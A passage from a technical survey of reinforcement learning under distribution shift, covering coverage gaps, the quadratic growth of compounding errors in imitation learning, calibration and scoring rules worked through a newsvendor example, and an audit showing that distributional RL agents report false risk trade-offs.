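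The joint distribution of states and observations has changed completely. Wibowo and colleagues argue that changes in several factors can never cancel out in the full joint distribution, because each factor generates a different part of the step. For example, mirroring the camera changes how a state looks but can't undo a change in how often the agent starts there. The definition is therefore exact for a tester who controls a simulator and can record the true state. An operator who has only the agent's observations may be unable to apply it, and Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to identify an unknown source of shift.

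### What offline researchers mean by shift

In offline reinforcement learning, "distributional shift" usually means something else. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) defines it as the difference between the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visits and those that the learned policy visits. This shift can occur even if the environment never changes. Wibowo and colleagues use the term "coverage gap", which avoids confusion with a change in the environment.

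The gap is hard to avoid because an offline agent is supposed to improve on the behavior in its data. Levine and colleagues write that the agent has to answer "what if" questions about courses of action that the dataset doesn't show. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) gives an extreme case, in which an agent learned to run from a dataset of purely random movements. A running agent reaches states that random movements rarely produce, so the better it runs, the less its dataset covers what it does. Data from a single policy make the problem worse because they cover a narrow range that the agent easily leaves.

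One way to measure the gap is the ratio

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\beta}(s,a)},$$

where the numerator is how often the learned policy takes action a in state s, and the denominator is how often that pair occurs in the data. If gripping a part by its edge makes up 0.1% of the dataset and 20% of what the learned policy does, the ratio is 200. Early theory assumed a limit on this ratio for every possible policy. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that penalising poorly covered actions relaxes this requirement. The data then need to cover only what the target policy can reach, and the amount needed depends on the size of the gap.

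Each meaning is useful for a different purpose. The component definition identifies a cause, which a tester can reproduce and an engineer may be able to repair. But it gives no common scale for severity, since equal amounts of noise in observations and in actions may not be equally harmful. It also excludes the coverage gap, so under this definition a policy can fail in unfamiliar states even when no shift has occurred.

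The coverage definition gives a ratio that is directly relevant to how much data an agent needs, but the ratio doesn't identify the cause of a shift and can fail to reflect one at all. When the customer starts charging for scratches, a frozen policy visits the same states and takes the same actions, so the ratio doesn't change. It can also fail to reflect a weakened motor, as in the earlier example of a frozen dynamics model.

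Some offline research requires both ideas. *Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift* (2025) combines a dataset from one environment with a much smaller one from another, where the same actions have different effects. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) treats environment shift and coverage as separate quantities and shows how together they determine whether old data are informative.

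### Why one mistake leads to another

A policy's mistake changes its next input, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't make the next one harder. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analysed this problem for a learner that copies an expert. The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network on recorded demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the observation. An expert driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. A learner that drifts slightly sees views it has hardly trained on, makes larger errors and drifts further.

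This is a coverage gap that arises within a single episode, and the loss it causes is easy to bound. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, where T is called the *horizon*, and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. The expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action from the expert at step t, in the states the expert visits, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the episode.

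1. Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would do, so it is in states that the expert visits. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
2. After that mistake, the learner may be somewhere the demonstrations never went, and its low error rate no longer applies. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps, where the expert would have paid nothing.
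3. Multiplying the probability by the cost and adding over all steps gives the bound.

Writing J for the expected total cost, π for the learner's policy and π* for the expert's,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon .$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and a horizon of 100, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10. A learner that agrees with the expert on 99.9% of decisions can lose the equivalent of ten steps out of a hundred. Doubling the horizon to 200 raises the bound to 40.

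The bound is tight. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step, so the learner has a 10% chance of going wrong immediately and then incurs a loss on all 100 steps. If the risk of error is the same at every step and the learner never recovers, the expected loss is about 4.9. This loss still grows roughly with the square of the horizon when the error rate is small. At an error rate of 0.01, the bound reaches 100, which is already the maximum loss for an episode, so it provides no useful guarantee.

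The loss can be much smaller when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1, the bound for the same figures is 0.1 instead of 10.

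For this bound, ε has to be the error rate in states that the learner itself visits. Their algorithm, DAgger, therefore lets the learner act, has the expert label each visited state with the action it would have taken, adds these labels to the training data and repeats. This doesn't help if a single mistake ruins the episode, because u is then about as large as T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training.

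### When the bound is too pessimistic

The bound assumes that the first mistake can spoil everything after it, but many mistakes are milder. A truck that starts braking a second late may still stop in time, and if its policy can continue properly from there, the mistake does very little harm.

The bound can also be misleading for longer tasks, because it treats ε as fixed. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which trains the learner to give the expert's actions high probability. They assume that the learner's network can represent the expert's policy. For a deterministic expert and a learner that uses the same parameters at every step, their bound on the reward lost relative to the expert grows only linearly with the horizon. If the total reward has a fixed range, as when a task either succeeds or fails, their bound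 doesn't grow with the horizon.

The reason is that the number of demonstrations limits the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in an episode, regardless of the episode's length. If that chance is 10%, the loss is at most 10 over 100 steps and 20 over 200, whereas a constant error rate of 0.001 per step would allow a loss of 40 over 200 steps. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues scaled rewards to make episodes of different lengths comparable and found that longer episodes did not increase the loss.

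Robotics experiments also suggest that compounding errors are sometimes a secondary problem. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* why robots often do better when they carry out several actions before observing again. Many researchers had thought this was because errors compound less. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, the best interval between observations depended much more on whether the demonstrator relied on memory than on steps to reduce compounding. The policies in these experiments were trained on at least 200 demonstrations, so the finding may not hold for smaller datasets.

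### When errors grow faster

The bound counts exact matches between learner and expert, which makes sense for a choice among stop, cruise and go. A learned steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measure the size of the error instead. They prove that for smooth, deterministic learners this error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. The result also covers offline reinforcement learning from expert data. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid this exponential growth.

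In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) find that the growth of error depends on the type of control. It can be as fast as 2ᵀ in general, but is roughly quadratic when each action is a target position that the robot reaches almost exactly. They also prove that acting on older observations can slow the growth, because earlier states contain less accumulated error. On 90 simulated tasks, policies that used the current observation succeeded 68.9% of the time, and those that used an older one succeeded 94.0% of the time. Part of that gain came from better imitation of pauses in the human demonstrations.

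Noisy demonstrations are another exception. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, prove that if the expert's actions are sometimes random, the number of demonstrations needed to match the noise-free expert from recordings alone can grow exponentially with the horizon T. This happens once the noise rate exceeds roughly 1/T, which is one action in a hundred for a 100-step task.

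The quadratic result serves only as a warning for reinforcement learning agents, which is how Levine and colleagues use it. It doesn't predict these agents' losses, because they learn from rewards and may have no expert to match. It does show how a small change in one component could lead to a large loss. If a knocked camera raised a cloned policy's error rate from 0.001 to 0.005, the worst-case loss over 100 steps would rise from 10 to 50.

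By the same arithmetic, a working uncertainty estimate could lower the bound on expected loss from 10 to 0.5. Suppose high uncertainty triggers an alarm that hands control to a fallback five steps after the first mistake, and the fallback finishes the episode as well as the expert would. At the original error rate, the chance of any mistake is at most 10%, so the expected loss is at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the learner's uncertainty stays low in the unfamiliar states, the alarm never goes off and the bound remains 10.

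## Calibrated forecasts and good decisions

The alarm in the last example helps only if the agent's uncertainty rises when it starts making mistakes. A tester can check an uncertainty estimate by comparing the stated probabilities with what happens, or by adding up the losses from decisions based on them. The two checks can lead to opposite conclusions, as a small stock-ordering problem shows.

### A shop that orders before it knows demand

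Every morning, a shop orders a perishable product without knowing that day's demand. Each unit of unmet demand costs 6 and each unsold unit costs 4. If the shop orders q units and demand is y, the day's cost is

$$C(q,y) = 6\max(y-q,0) + 4\max(q-y,0).$$

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same kind of cost to compare demand forecasts.

Suppose daily demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. One more unit saves 6 if demand exceeds the order and wastes 4 if it doesn't. Adding units therefore pays until the probability that demand falls below the order reaches 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. The best order is the 60% quantile of demand, 100 + 0.253 × 20 ≈ 105, which costs about 77 a day on average. That cost comes from random variation in demand, so learning more about the distribution can't reduce it.

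### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

A forecast is *calibrated* if events that it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. For a continuous outcome Y, such as demand, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define calibration through quantiles:

$$P\big(Y \le F^{-1}(p)\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

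Here F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and F⁻¹(p) is its quantile at level p. Demand should fall below the 60% quantile on 60% of days.

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes inside a stated interval. With lower and upper limits lᵢ and uᵢ on day i, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,].$$

The shop's 90% interval runs from about 67 to 133, so its coverage should be close to 0.9. An interval that is too high can still have the right coverage if all its misses fall below it. A stricter test compares several quantiles with the data. If p̂ⱼ is the fraction of outcomes below the quantile at level pⱼ, Malik and colleagues measure the calibration error as

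$$\sum_j (\hat p_j - p_j)^2 .$$

*Sharpness* is how concentrated a forecast is, and a calibrated forecast can be far from sharp. Suppose half the days are quiet, with demand centred on 80, and half are busy, with demand centred on 120. The standard deviation is 10 on both kinds of day, and the shop knows each morning which kind it is. A forecast that ignores this information and always gives the overall mixture is calibrated. Its 90% interval, again about 67 to 133, even covers 90% of demands on each kind of day.

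But the interval is twice as wide as necessary. A shop that relies on this forecast orders 112 units every day, at an average cost of about 94. If it took the day into account, it would order about 83 or 123 units, depending on the day, and its average cost would fall to about 39.

### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into one number, here a penalty, so lower is better. It is *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. The *log score* is

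$$-\log f(y),$$

where f is the forecast's probability density. It is severe on outcomes that the forecast made nearly impossible. For a normal forecast it is equivalent to the loss that trains the dynamics models of Chua and colleagues.

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, compares the whole cumulative distribution with a step at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[y\le x]\big)^2dx .$$

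It has the same units as the outcome. For a forecast of a single value with no spread, it is the absolute error.

The *pinball loss* scores one quantile. QR-DQN uses it to learn quantiles of the return. Here, the target is demand and the estimate is the shop's order. At τ = 0.6, the loss is 0.6 per unit short and 0.4 per unit over, so the shop's daily cost is exactly ten times the pinball loss of its order. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels τ from 0 to 1, so it also counts quantiles that the shop never uses.

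Malik and colleagues note that every proper scoring rule splits into a calibration term and a sharpness term. A single score can't show which term made it poor. The forecast that ignores the kind of day has an expected CRPS of 12.8, compared with 5.6 for the one that uses it. Both forecasts are calibrated, so the whole difference is in sharpness.

### Expected cost, regret and tail cost

Decision quality depends on the order as well as the forecast. The expected cost of an order q, when demand really follows the distribution F, is

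$$c(q,F)=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim F}[C(q,Y)],$$

and its *regret* is the excess over the best possible order:

$$R(q,F)=c(q,F)-\min_{q'}c(q',F).$$

*What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) uses this definition to study shops whose records show demand only up to the stock they held.

*Tail cost* is CVaR applied to costs, for example the average cost of the worst 5% of days. The order of 105 has a tail cost of about 231. An order of about 110 would lower the tail cost to 225 but raise the expected cost from 77 to 79, so a shop has to decide which to minimize.

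If mean demand moves to 130 and the shop keeps ordering 105, its expected cost rises to about 160. The new best order, 135, would still cost 77, so the regret is 83. The tail cost rises to about 397. Coverage of the old 90% interval falls to about 56%, a kind of failure that researchers have also measured in trained networks. In this case, a coverage test and a cost test would both detect the problem.

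If demand stays the same but the cost of a shortage rises from 6 to 36, the forecast is still as well calibrated as before. However, the order of 105 now costs about 248 a day, while the best order, about 126, would cost 140. Wibowo and colleagues would call this a reward shift, and no test of the demand forecast can detect it.

A bad forecast can also lead to the best order. Suppose true demand still has a mean of 100 and a deviation of 20, but the forecast has a mean of 103.8 and a deviation of only 5. Its 60% quantile happens to be 105, so the regret is zero, although its 90% interval covers just 31% of days. The same forecast could lead to a poor order if costs changed. If a shortage cost 36, the shop would order 110 and pay about 197, when the best order would cost 140. Calibration at every level is valuable mainly because it protects decisions whose costs nobody knew when the forecast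 was made.

| Forecast and conditions (shortage 6, surplus 4) | Coverage of 90% interval | Expected CRPS | Order | Expected cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 90% | 11.3 | 105 | 77 | 0 |
| Overconfident forecast with the right 60% quantile | 31% | 13.9 | 105 | 77 | 0 |
| Mean demand moves to 130, forecast unchanged | 56% | 22.9 | 105 | 160 | 83 |
| Quiet and busy days, forecast ignores the day | 90% | 12.8 | 112 | 94 | 55 |
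| Quiet and busy days, forecast uses the day | 90% | 5.6 | 83 or 123 | 39 | 0 |

Studies of real inventory problems find similar mismatches. *Deepbullwhip* (2026) cites work by Ban and Rudin in which machine learning improved forecast accuracy by 20% without lowering inventory cost, because shortages cost far more than surplus. In the spare-parts simulations of *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026), older methods designed for irregular demand often led to much lower costs than methods with better accuracy scores. One likely reason is that accuracy scores measure the error of the central forecast, while the best order quantity depends on a high quantile of demand when shortages are expensive.

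The calibration of that quantile can matter a great deal. *A two stage statistical framework for cold start spare part demand forecasting* set orders at each forecast's 95% quantile. The orders met 86% of demand with forecasts from DeepAR, a widely used forecasting network, and 95% with the framework's own forecasts, with only about 6% more stock on average.

### Which decisions a score stands for

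Someone comparing forecasters often doesn't know which decisions people will base on them. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, ask what a score then implies about those decisions. They take a family of decision problems that differ in a parameter θ, such as the ratio of two costs. A metric M is *decision-aligned* with the family if there are weights π(θ) and a strictly increasing function h for which

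$$h\big(M(f)\big)=\int -U_\theta(f)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta \quad\text{for all forecasts } f,$$

where U_θ(f) is the utility of acting optimally on the forecasts f. The function h may depend on the observed outcomes but the weights may not. They prove that this is equivalent to ranking any two sets of forecasts, ties included, exactly as their weighted average utility does.

The CRPS meets this condition for stock orders. It ranks forecasts by their average cost to shops with every possible ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost, weighted equally. That is reasonable for a forecaster with many unknown customers, but a shop that knows its own ratio would do better with the pinball loss at 0.6.

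Calibration error fails the condition for any decision whose total loss is a sum over separate cases. Suppose a tester checks a 90% interval on ten days. If nine outcomes fall inside, one more miss lowers coverage to 80% and increases the calibration error. If all ten fall inside, one miss lowers coverage to 90% and eliminates the error. Whether the same change in one day's forecast raises or lowers calibration error therefore depends on the other nine days, but its effect on that day's loss does not.

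Proper scores can be aligned with yes-or-no decisions, but the weights differ:

- The log score puts most weight on decisions where one kind of mistake is almost free.
- The Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability, weights all cost ratios equally.
- Accuracy considers only the case where both mistakes cost the same.

Schneider and colleagues call all of these weightings pathological. That seems too harsh for the Brier score, since equal weights are defensible when we know nothing about the costs.

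They also analyse a choice that resembles handing control to a fallback. A system either acts on its prediction and incurs the squared error, or abstains and incurs a fixed penalty. Mean squared error can't rank systems for this choice because it ignores their stated uncertainty. The log score can if the predicted variances stay above some minimum, but it puts most of its weight on cases where the penalty for abstaining is almost zero.

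Their alternative is to choose the decision family and the weights openly, and use the resulting average as the metric. For yes-or-no decisions, their default weights peak where a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. They tested the approach with ten classification models and ten regression models on five datasets each. They ranked the models by each metric and by utility, then compared each metric's ranking with the utility ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. For abstention decisions on a wine-quality dataset, the log score had a median τ of −0.48 and the new metric had one of 0.66.

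That comparison favours the new metrics, because the test decisions came from the same families and weights. The case studies with outside payoffs are more informative, and their results are weaker. In one, a Belgian wind farm had to decide how much electricity to sell a day ahead. The two new metrics each had a median τ of 0.16, meaning they ranked about 58% of model pairs in the same order as actual profit did, and their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges included zero. Calibration error did worse, at −0.24. The new metrics did better in credit approval, where one had the strongest agreement with the payoff of any metric, and in peer-to-peer lending, where one came second.

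Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting such metrics alongside the usual scores, for at least two kinds of decision and with the weights stated. They say the metrics do not diagnose robustness. The theory also assumes a fixed set of outcomes, while a reinforcement learning agent's actions change what it has to predict next. Evaluating such an agent therefore still requires running the policy and measuring its return.

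### Calibrating a learned dynamics model

Malik and colleagues asked in 2019 whether better calibration improves planning. Their method adds a *recalibrator*, a function that corrects a model's stated probabilities using data held out from training. Suppose the shop's forecast has the right mean, 100, but a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20. In the held-out data, 60% of demands would fall below 105, the forecast's 69% quantile. The shop can then order 105 without retraining the forecaster. In reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly collects new experience, retrains its dynamics model and recalibrator, and plans with the corrected model.

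In theory, a calibrated model gives the right average for any function of the outcome alone. Malik and colleagues extend this to the value of a policy, if the dynamics model is calibrated. Calibrating only part of the model isn't enough. The demand forecast that ignores whether a day is quiet or busy gives the correct average cost for any fixed order, such as 94 for an order of 112. But it predicts a cost of about 118 for the rule of ordering 83 on quiet days and 123 on busy ones, when the true cost is 39, so a planner that relied on it would reject the best policy.

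They also argue that calibration matters much more than sharpness in reinforcement learning. The stock example gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a forecast uses the day but has a standard deviation of 5 instead of the true 10. Its 90% interval covers only 59% of demands, yet the orders based on it still cost about 39.

In their inventory experiment, an agent ordered the 100 best-selling items for an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, and the reward counted wasted units and unmet demand equally. Recalibration reduced their combined total over the three-month test from 20,506 to 16,793 units, a drop of 18%, although the paper's text gives 14%. Unmet demand fell from 17,358 units to 9,327, while waste rose from 3,148 to 7,466. If a wasted unit had cost more than about 1.9 times as much as a missed sale, the recalibrated agent's orders would have been worse than the uncalibrated agent's.

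Recalibration also helped exploration when the underlying model was wrong. On a census dataset, it raised the score of an algorithm that picks the option with the highest plausible reward from 208 to 604 points, out of a possible 1,200. On artificial data that fitted the model's assumptions, it made no significant difference. In simulated robotics, Malik and colleagues recalibrated a version of Chua and colleagues' dynamics ensemble. On a running task, the recalibrated ensemble came close to the best known performance with half as many samples as the previous leading method.

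Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a miscalibrated model can still plan well if it ranks the actions correctly. Their method is impractical for models that predict many interdependent quantities, and it can produce calibrated but very wide intervals.

Recalibration also depends on recent data. After mean demand moves to 130, a recalibrator fitted earlier would still lead the shop to stock 105 units. With enough new data, it could learn that 60% of demands now fall below 135, the old forecast's 96% quantile. But a shop that stocks 105 units would sell out on about 89% of days, and its recorded sales would never exceed 105, even when demand did. Malik and colleagues used sales as a stand-in for demand.

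Later work with changed dynamics has had mixed results. *Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model* (2026) corrects a dynamics model's predictions during use without retraining it. The correction reduced prediction error by 4.3% to 19.1%, and in a walking task it changed the planner's top choice in 89 of 100 saved states. The new choices aren't necessarily better, so determining whether the correction helps requires measuring the return.

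*Calibration-risk routing for controlled world-model adaptation* (2026) measures returns under changed dynamics. Its method clearly beat Soft Actor-Critic on three simulated robots. The difference in return between the new method and MBPO, a strong method that trains a policy inside a learned model, was uncertain on all three, although the new method broke fewer safety limits on one of them.

### What recent systems report

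Papers use the word "calibrated" for several different properties. *MA-WAM* (2026), a planner for teams of agents, measures calibration by the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 over 30 settings. This measure suits a planner that only has to choose the best candidate. But predictions that were twice the true returns would have a perfect rank correlation and still be too inaccurate to compare with a fallback threshold or a limit on CVaR.

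*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) defines a model as calibrated if, with high probability, the true dynamics differ from its predictions by no more than a set multiple of its stated uncertainty everywhere. Very wide intervals also satisfy this definition. The paper assumes this property and describes the assumption as very common.

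*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) trains a predictor of whether a robot will finish its task. Using the predictor to choose among actions proposed by an existing policy raised the success rate by 15% on a set of simulated tasks. The gain shows that the predictor is useful for control, but not how much of the improvement came from calibration and how much from having a success predictor at all.

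Some systems that combine demand forecasts with reinforcement learning use little of the forecast's distribution. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Integrated Demand Forecasting and Inventory Optimization* trains its forecaster on squared error, which is the same whether the forecast's stated standard deviation is 10 or 20. In *An Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Framework for Joint Demand Forecasting and Inventory Optimization*, Chen and Chen (2025) give their agent both the mean and the variance of predicted demand. They also penalise the agent's failures more when the stated uncertainty is low, so a miscalibrated variance would distort the reward. Their abstract reports 28–40% lower costs and a service level 5–10 percentage points higher, but no measure of calibration.

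Forecasting studies without a learning agent can be more thorough. *AI for Intelligent Transportation Systems* describes a comparison of demand forecasts for a Danish campus shuttle. The comparison reported the pinball loss and both the coverage and average width of the 5–95% interval.

*UAMDP* (Koren, Peretz and colleagues, 2025) reports more than most papers because it measures both the agent's forecasts and its decisions. The agent updates its beliefs about the environment, samples a plausible version of it and plans to maximise CVaR. The paper tests it on trading a stock index and on ordering clothing for the retailer H&M. In trading, the agent's forecast error (CRPS) was 0.008, against 0.012 for the best competing forecasters. Its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation, was 1.74 against 1.54. The paper describes this ratio as daily, but that would be about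 28 over a year, which is implausibly high for a real trading strategy.

Of the seven forecasters compared, the one with the best CRPS had the lowest coverage at the 95% level. Its 95% intervals contained 90.2% of stock returns, so returns fell outside them almost twice as often as the stated 5%. This is a serious weakness for an agent that plans around its worst cases.

Koren and colleagues nevertheless call the forecasts well calibrated, because a statistical test showed no significant deviation. The test results are hard to interpret, because the agent's forecasts deviated by 0.056 with a p-value of 0.21, while a competitor's deviated by 0.052 with a p-value of 0.001. With equal sample sizes, the larger deviation should have the smaller p-value. Koren and colleagues also found that the forecasts became visibly overconfident when the agent planned more than 64 steps ahead.

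To test robustness, Koren and colleagues added random noise to the agent's input features and left the environment's dynamics unchanged. The average reward fell from 0.12 without noise to 0.06 at the highest noise level. They do not report coverage or CRPS for the noisy runs, so it is unclear whether the forecasts widened as the reward fell.

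## Whether the risks an agent reports are real

A forecast of an agent's return is harder to check than a forecast of a shop's daily demand, because an agent rarely meets the same state twice and each visit yields only one return. Many users therefore accept the learned return distribution without checking it. Hoel and colleagues, for instance, use it to estimate risk in traffic. If the distribution is already wrong under nominal conditions, a shift adds further errors.

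There are theoretical reasons to doubt the risks an agent reports. Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) showed that the spread of a network's quantiles mixes chance in the environment with the agent's ignorance. For a fixed policy, the exact quantile update has a single fixed point (*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, 2026), but this need not be the true distribution. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) gives an example in which an estimate with two quantiles puts half the probability on a return of 20, although the true return is always below 20. With 100 quantiles, the fit is very close. Neither result shows how large the errors are in a neural network whose policy keeps changing during training.

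*Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, 2026) measured these errors in trained agents, at the states where those errors could change a decision.

### The excess Wasserstein gap

At each state, the audit takes the two actions with the highest estimated means and compares their learned return distributions. The *Wasserstein distance* W₁ between two distributions is the average distance between matching quantiles. The *excess Wasserstein gap* is what remains after subtracting the difference in means:

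$$\Delta_x = W_1(Z_1,Z_2) - |\mu_1-\mu_2| .$$

The two policies used earlier to explain CVaR can serve as an example if we treat them as two actions. One has equally likely returns of −10, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the other always returns 1. Their quantiles differ by 11, 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the distance between them is the average, 5.4. Their means differ by 1, so the excess gap is 4.4. If the second action instead had equally likely returns of −12, 0, 2, 4 and 6, every quantile would be 2 lower than the first action's. The distance and the difference in means would both be 2, so the excess gap would be 0.

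To see why, plot the two cumulative distributions, F and G. W₁ is the total area between the curves. The difference in means is the same area, except that stretches where F is above G cancel stretches where it is below. Writing A₊ and A₋ for the two areas,

$$\Delta_x = (A_+ + A_-) - |A_+ - A_-| = 2\min(A_+, A_-).$$

In the first example, the areas are 3.2 and 2.2, which again gives 4.4. The gap is zero exactly when one of the areas is zero, which means the curves never cross. One action's return is then at least as high as the other's at every quantile, a relation called *first-order stochastic dominance*. CVaR and every other risk measure that favours higher returns will rank the two actions the same way. A positive gap means the network predicts a *risk trade-off*, so a cautious agent and one that maximises the mean might choose differently.

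The statistic is designed to exclude some errors. If the network predicts the same far-too-wide distribution for both actions, the gap is still zero, because the error doesn't affect the choice between them.

### Replaying the future from saved states

Prasad trained 33 agents on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10×10 grid. QR-DQN had five runs per game, and C51 and IQN had three each. The audit of each agent has four steps:

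1. The agent plays, with 5% random actions, until it has visited 2,000 different states. The audit ranks these by the excess gap in the network's output.
2. It selects 49 states, seven from each of seven bands of the ranking. The first two bands make up the top 2%, which are the states where the network predicts the largest trade-offs.
3. It restarts the game from saved copies of the simulator, forces one of the two actions, and lets the agent's usual policy play on until the game ends or 1,000 steps pass. It does this 2,000 times for each action.
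4. It computes the excess gap from the returns of these *rollouts*.

The rollouts differ because objects appear at random and, 10% of the time, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

The audit *refutes* a predicted trade-off if the network's gap is above the 97.5th percentile of the gaps obtained by resampling the rollouts. It *confirms* a trade-off if the measured gap is larger than noise would produce. To estimate the noise, Prasad splits the rollouts of a single action into halves and computes the gap between them. Both tests correct for the number of states tested.

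Refutation compares the network with the simulator, while confirmation uses only the rollouts to establish whether a trade-off exists. A state can therefore meet both criteria if the trade-off is real but the network exaggerates it. Many states meet neither, because a very small prediction is hard to refute.

Two earlier versions of the audit gave wrong results, and Prasad describes both because the mistakes are easy to repeat. The first copied the simulator together with its random number generator. Every rollout from a copy then produced the same future, so the audit classified all the predicted risk as false. Prasad noticed the mistake because a game with random spawns had become predictable. Giving each copy a new random seed fixes this.

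The second version made the opposite error. Two finite samples from the same distribution almost always differ, so the measured gap between them is positive even though the true gap is zero. This noise floor shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts. At one Breakout state with highly variable returns, it averaged about 0.07 with 200 rollouts and exceeded 0.22 in one case out of twenty. A fixed threshold of 0.05 confirmed two thirds of the predictions, but all of those confirmations were due to noise. Using 2,000 rollouts cuts the floor by a factor of about 3.2, and the split-half comparison accounts for the remaining noise. The final version can detect trade-offs larger than about 0.07 at a typical state.

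### False alarms in three games

Between 40% and 95% of the largest predicted trade-offs were false, depending on the algorithm and the game:

| Share refuted in the top 2% | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

Lower in the ranking, the audit refuted 5% to 20% of states. It confirmed none of the 1,617 states it examined across the three algorithms. Nine QR-DQN states passed the test within individual runs, but none passed after correction when Prasad pooled each game's runs.

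The most convincing cases, which need no statistical analysis, are Breakout states where the ball is already lost and all 2,000 futures end with the same return. The correct return distribution for both actions is therefore a single point, but QR-DQN gave them wide distributions that crossed, with an excess gap of up to 0.44. Such states made up a fifth of QR-DQN's top predictions in Breakout.

Hidden information doesn't seem to explain the errors. An observation can correspond to several underlying game states, which would justify some spread. But where the saved copies of a state led to similar average returns, the refutation rate for QR-DQN was still 80% in Breakout and 91% in Asterix. (Seaquest had only one such state in the top 2%.)

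More training didn't help either. In Breakout, QR-DQN's refutation rate was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after three million, while its score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The errors also differed from run to run. When Prasad gave the same observation to the other four QR-DQN networks trained on that game, they typically reproduced only 3.8% of the predicted gap. This suggests that the ranking mostly reflects noise, and a ranking like that puts the largest errors at the top.

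Prasad tested whether the network placed its large predictions better than chance by shuffling each run's predicted gaps among its audited states and repeating the refutation test 1,000 times. In the top 2%, the test refuted an average of 81% of the shuffled predictions and 79% of the real ones, a difference well within chance. The correlation between predicted and measured gaps was also close to zero for every algorithm and game.

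Prasad also audited two published QR-DQN agents trained on full Atari games. For Breakout, all 14 top predictions were false: the average gap was 0.184 predicted and 0.000 measured. For Seaquest, the predictions were so small that the audit could refute only 2 of 14. Both agents had trained without random repeats of their actions, so they had not encountered the randomness that the audit added. The result shows how large the false spread can be in a strong agent, but it doesn't test whether such an agent can learn real risk. Prasad tried to train agents with the repeats, but they scored too low to be worth auditing.

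### A game with known risks

An audit that never confirms a reported risk may be unable to detect real ones. Prasad therefore built RiskyGrid, a ten-step corridor in which the size of every risk is known. At each step, the agent either takes a certain reward of 0.5 or bets on a fair coin that pays 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g. The stake g varies between 0 and 2 and is included in the agent's observation. Both choices have the same mean reward, so when g is above zero they differ only in risk.

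The audit confirmed 143 of 147 states (97%), and the other four had a stake of zero. In a fainter version with stakes between 0.05 and 0.4, it confirmed 96% to 100% of the real trade-offs at every stake size. QR-DQN's predicted gaps also correlated well with the measured ones, at 0.92 in the first version and 0.89 in the second, but they were too small. At a stake of 0.4, it predicted an average gap of 0.17, while the measured gap was 0.35.

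So the audit would probably have found trade-offs in the MinAtar games if they had been common. It is less clear that QR-DQN would have learned them, because RiskyGrid displays each stake and settles each bet immediately, while a risky move in Seaquest may not go wrong until many steps later.

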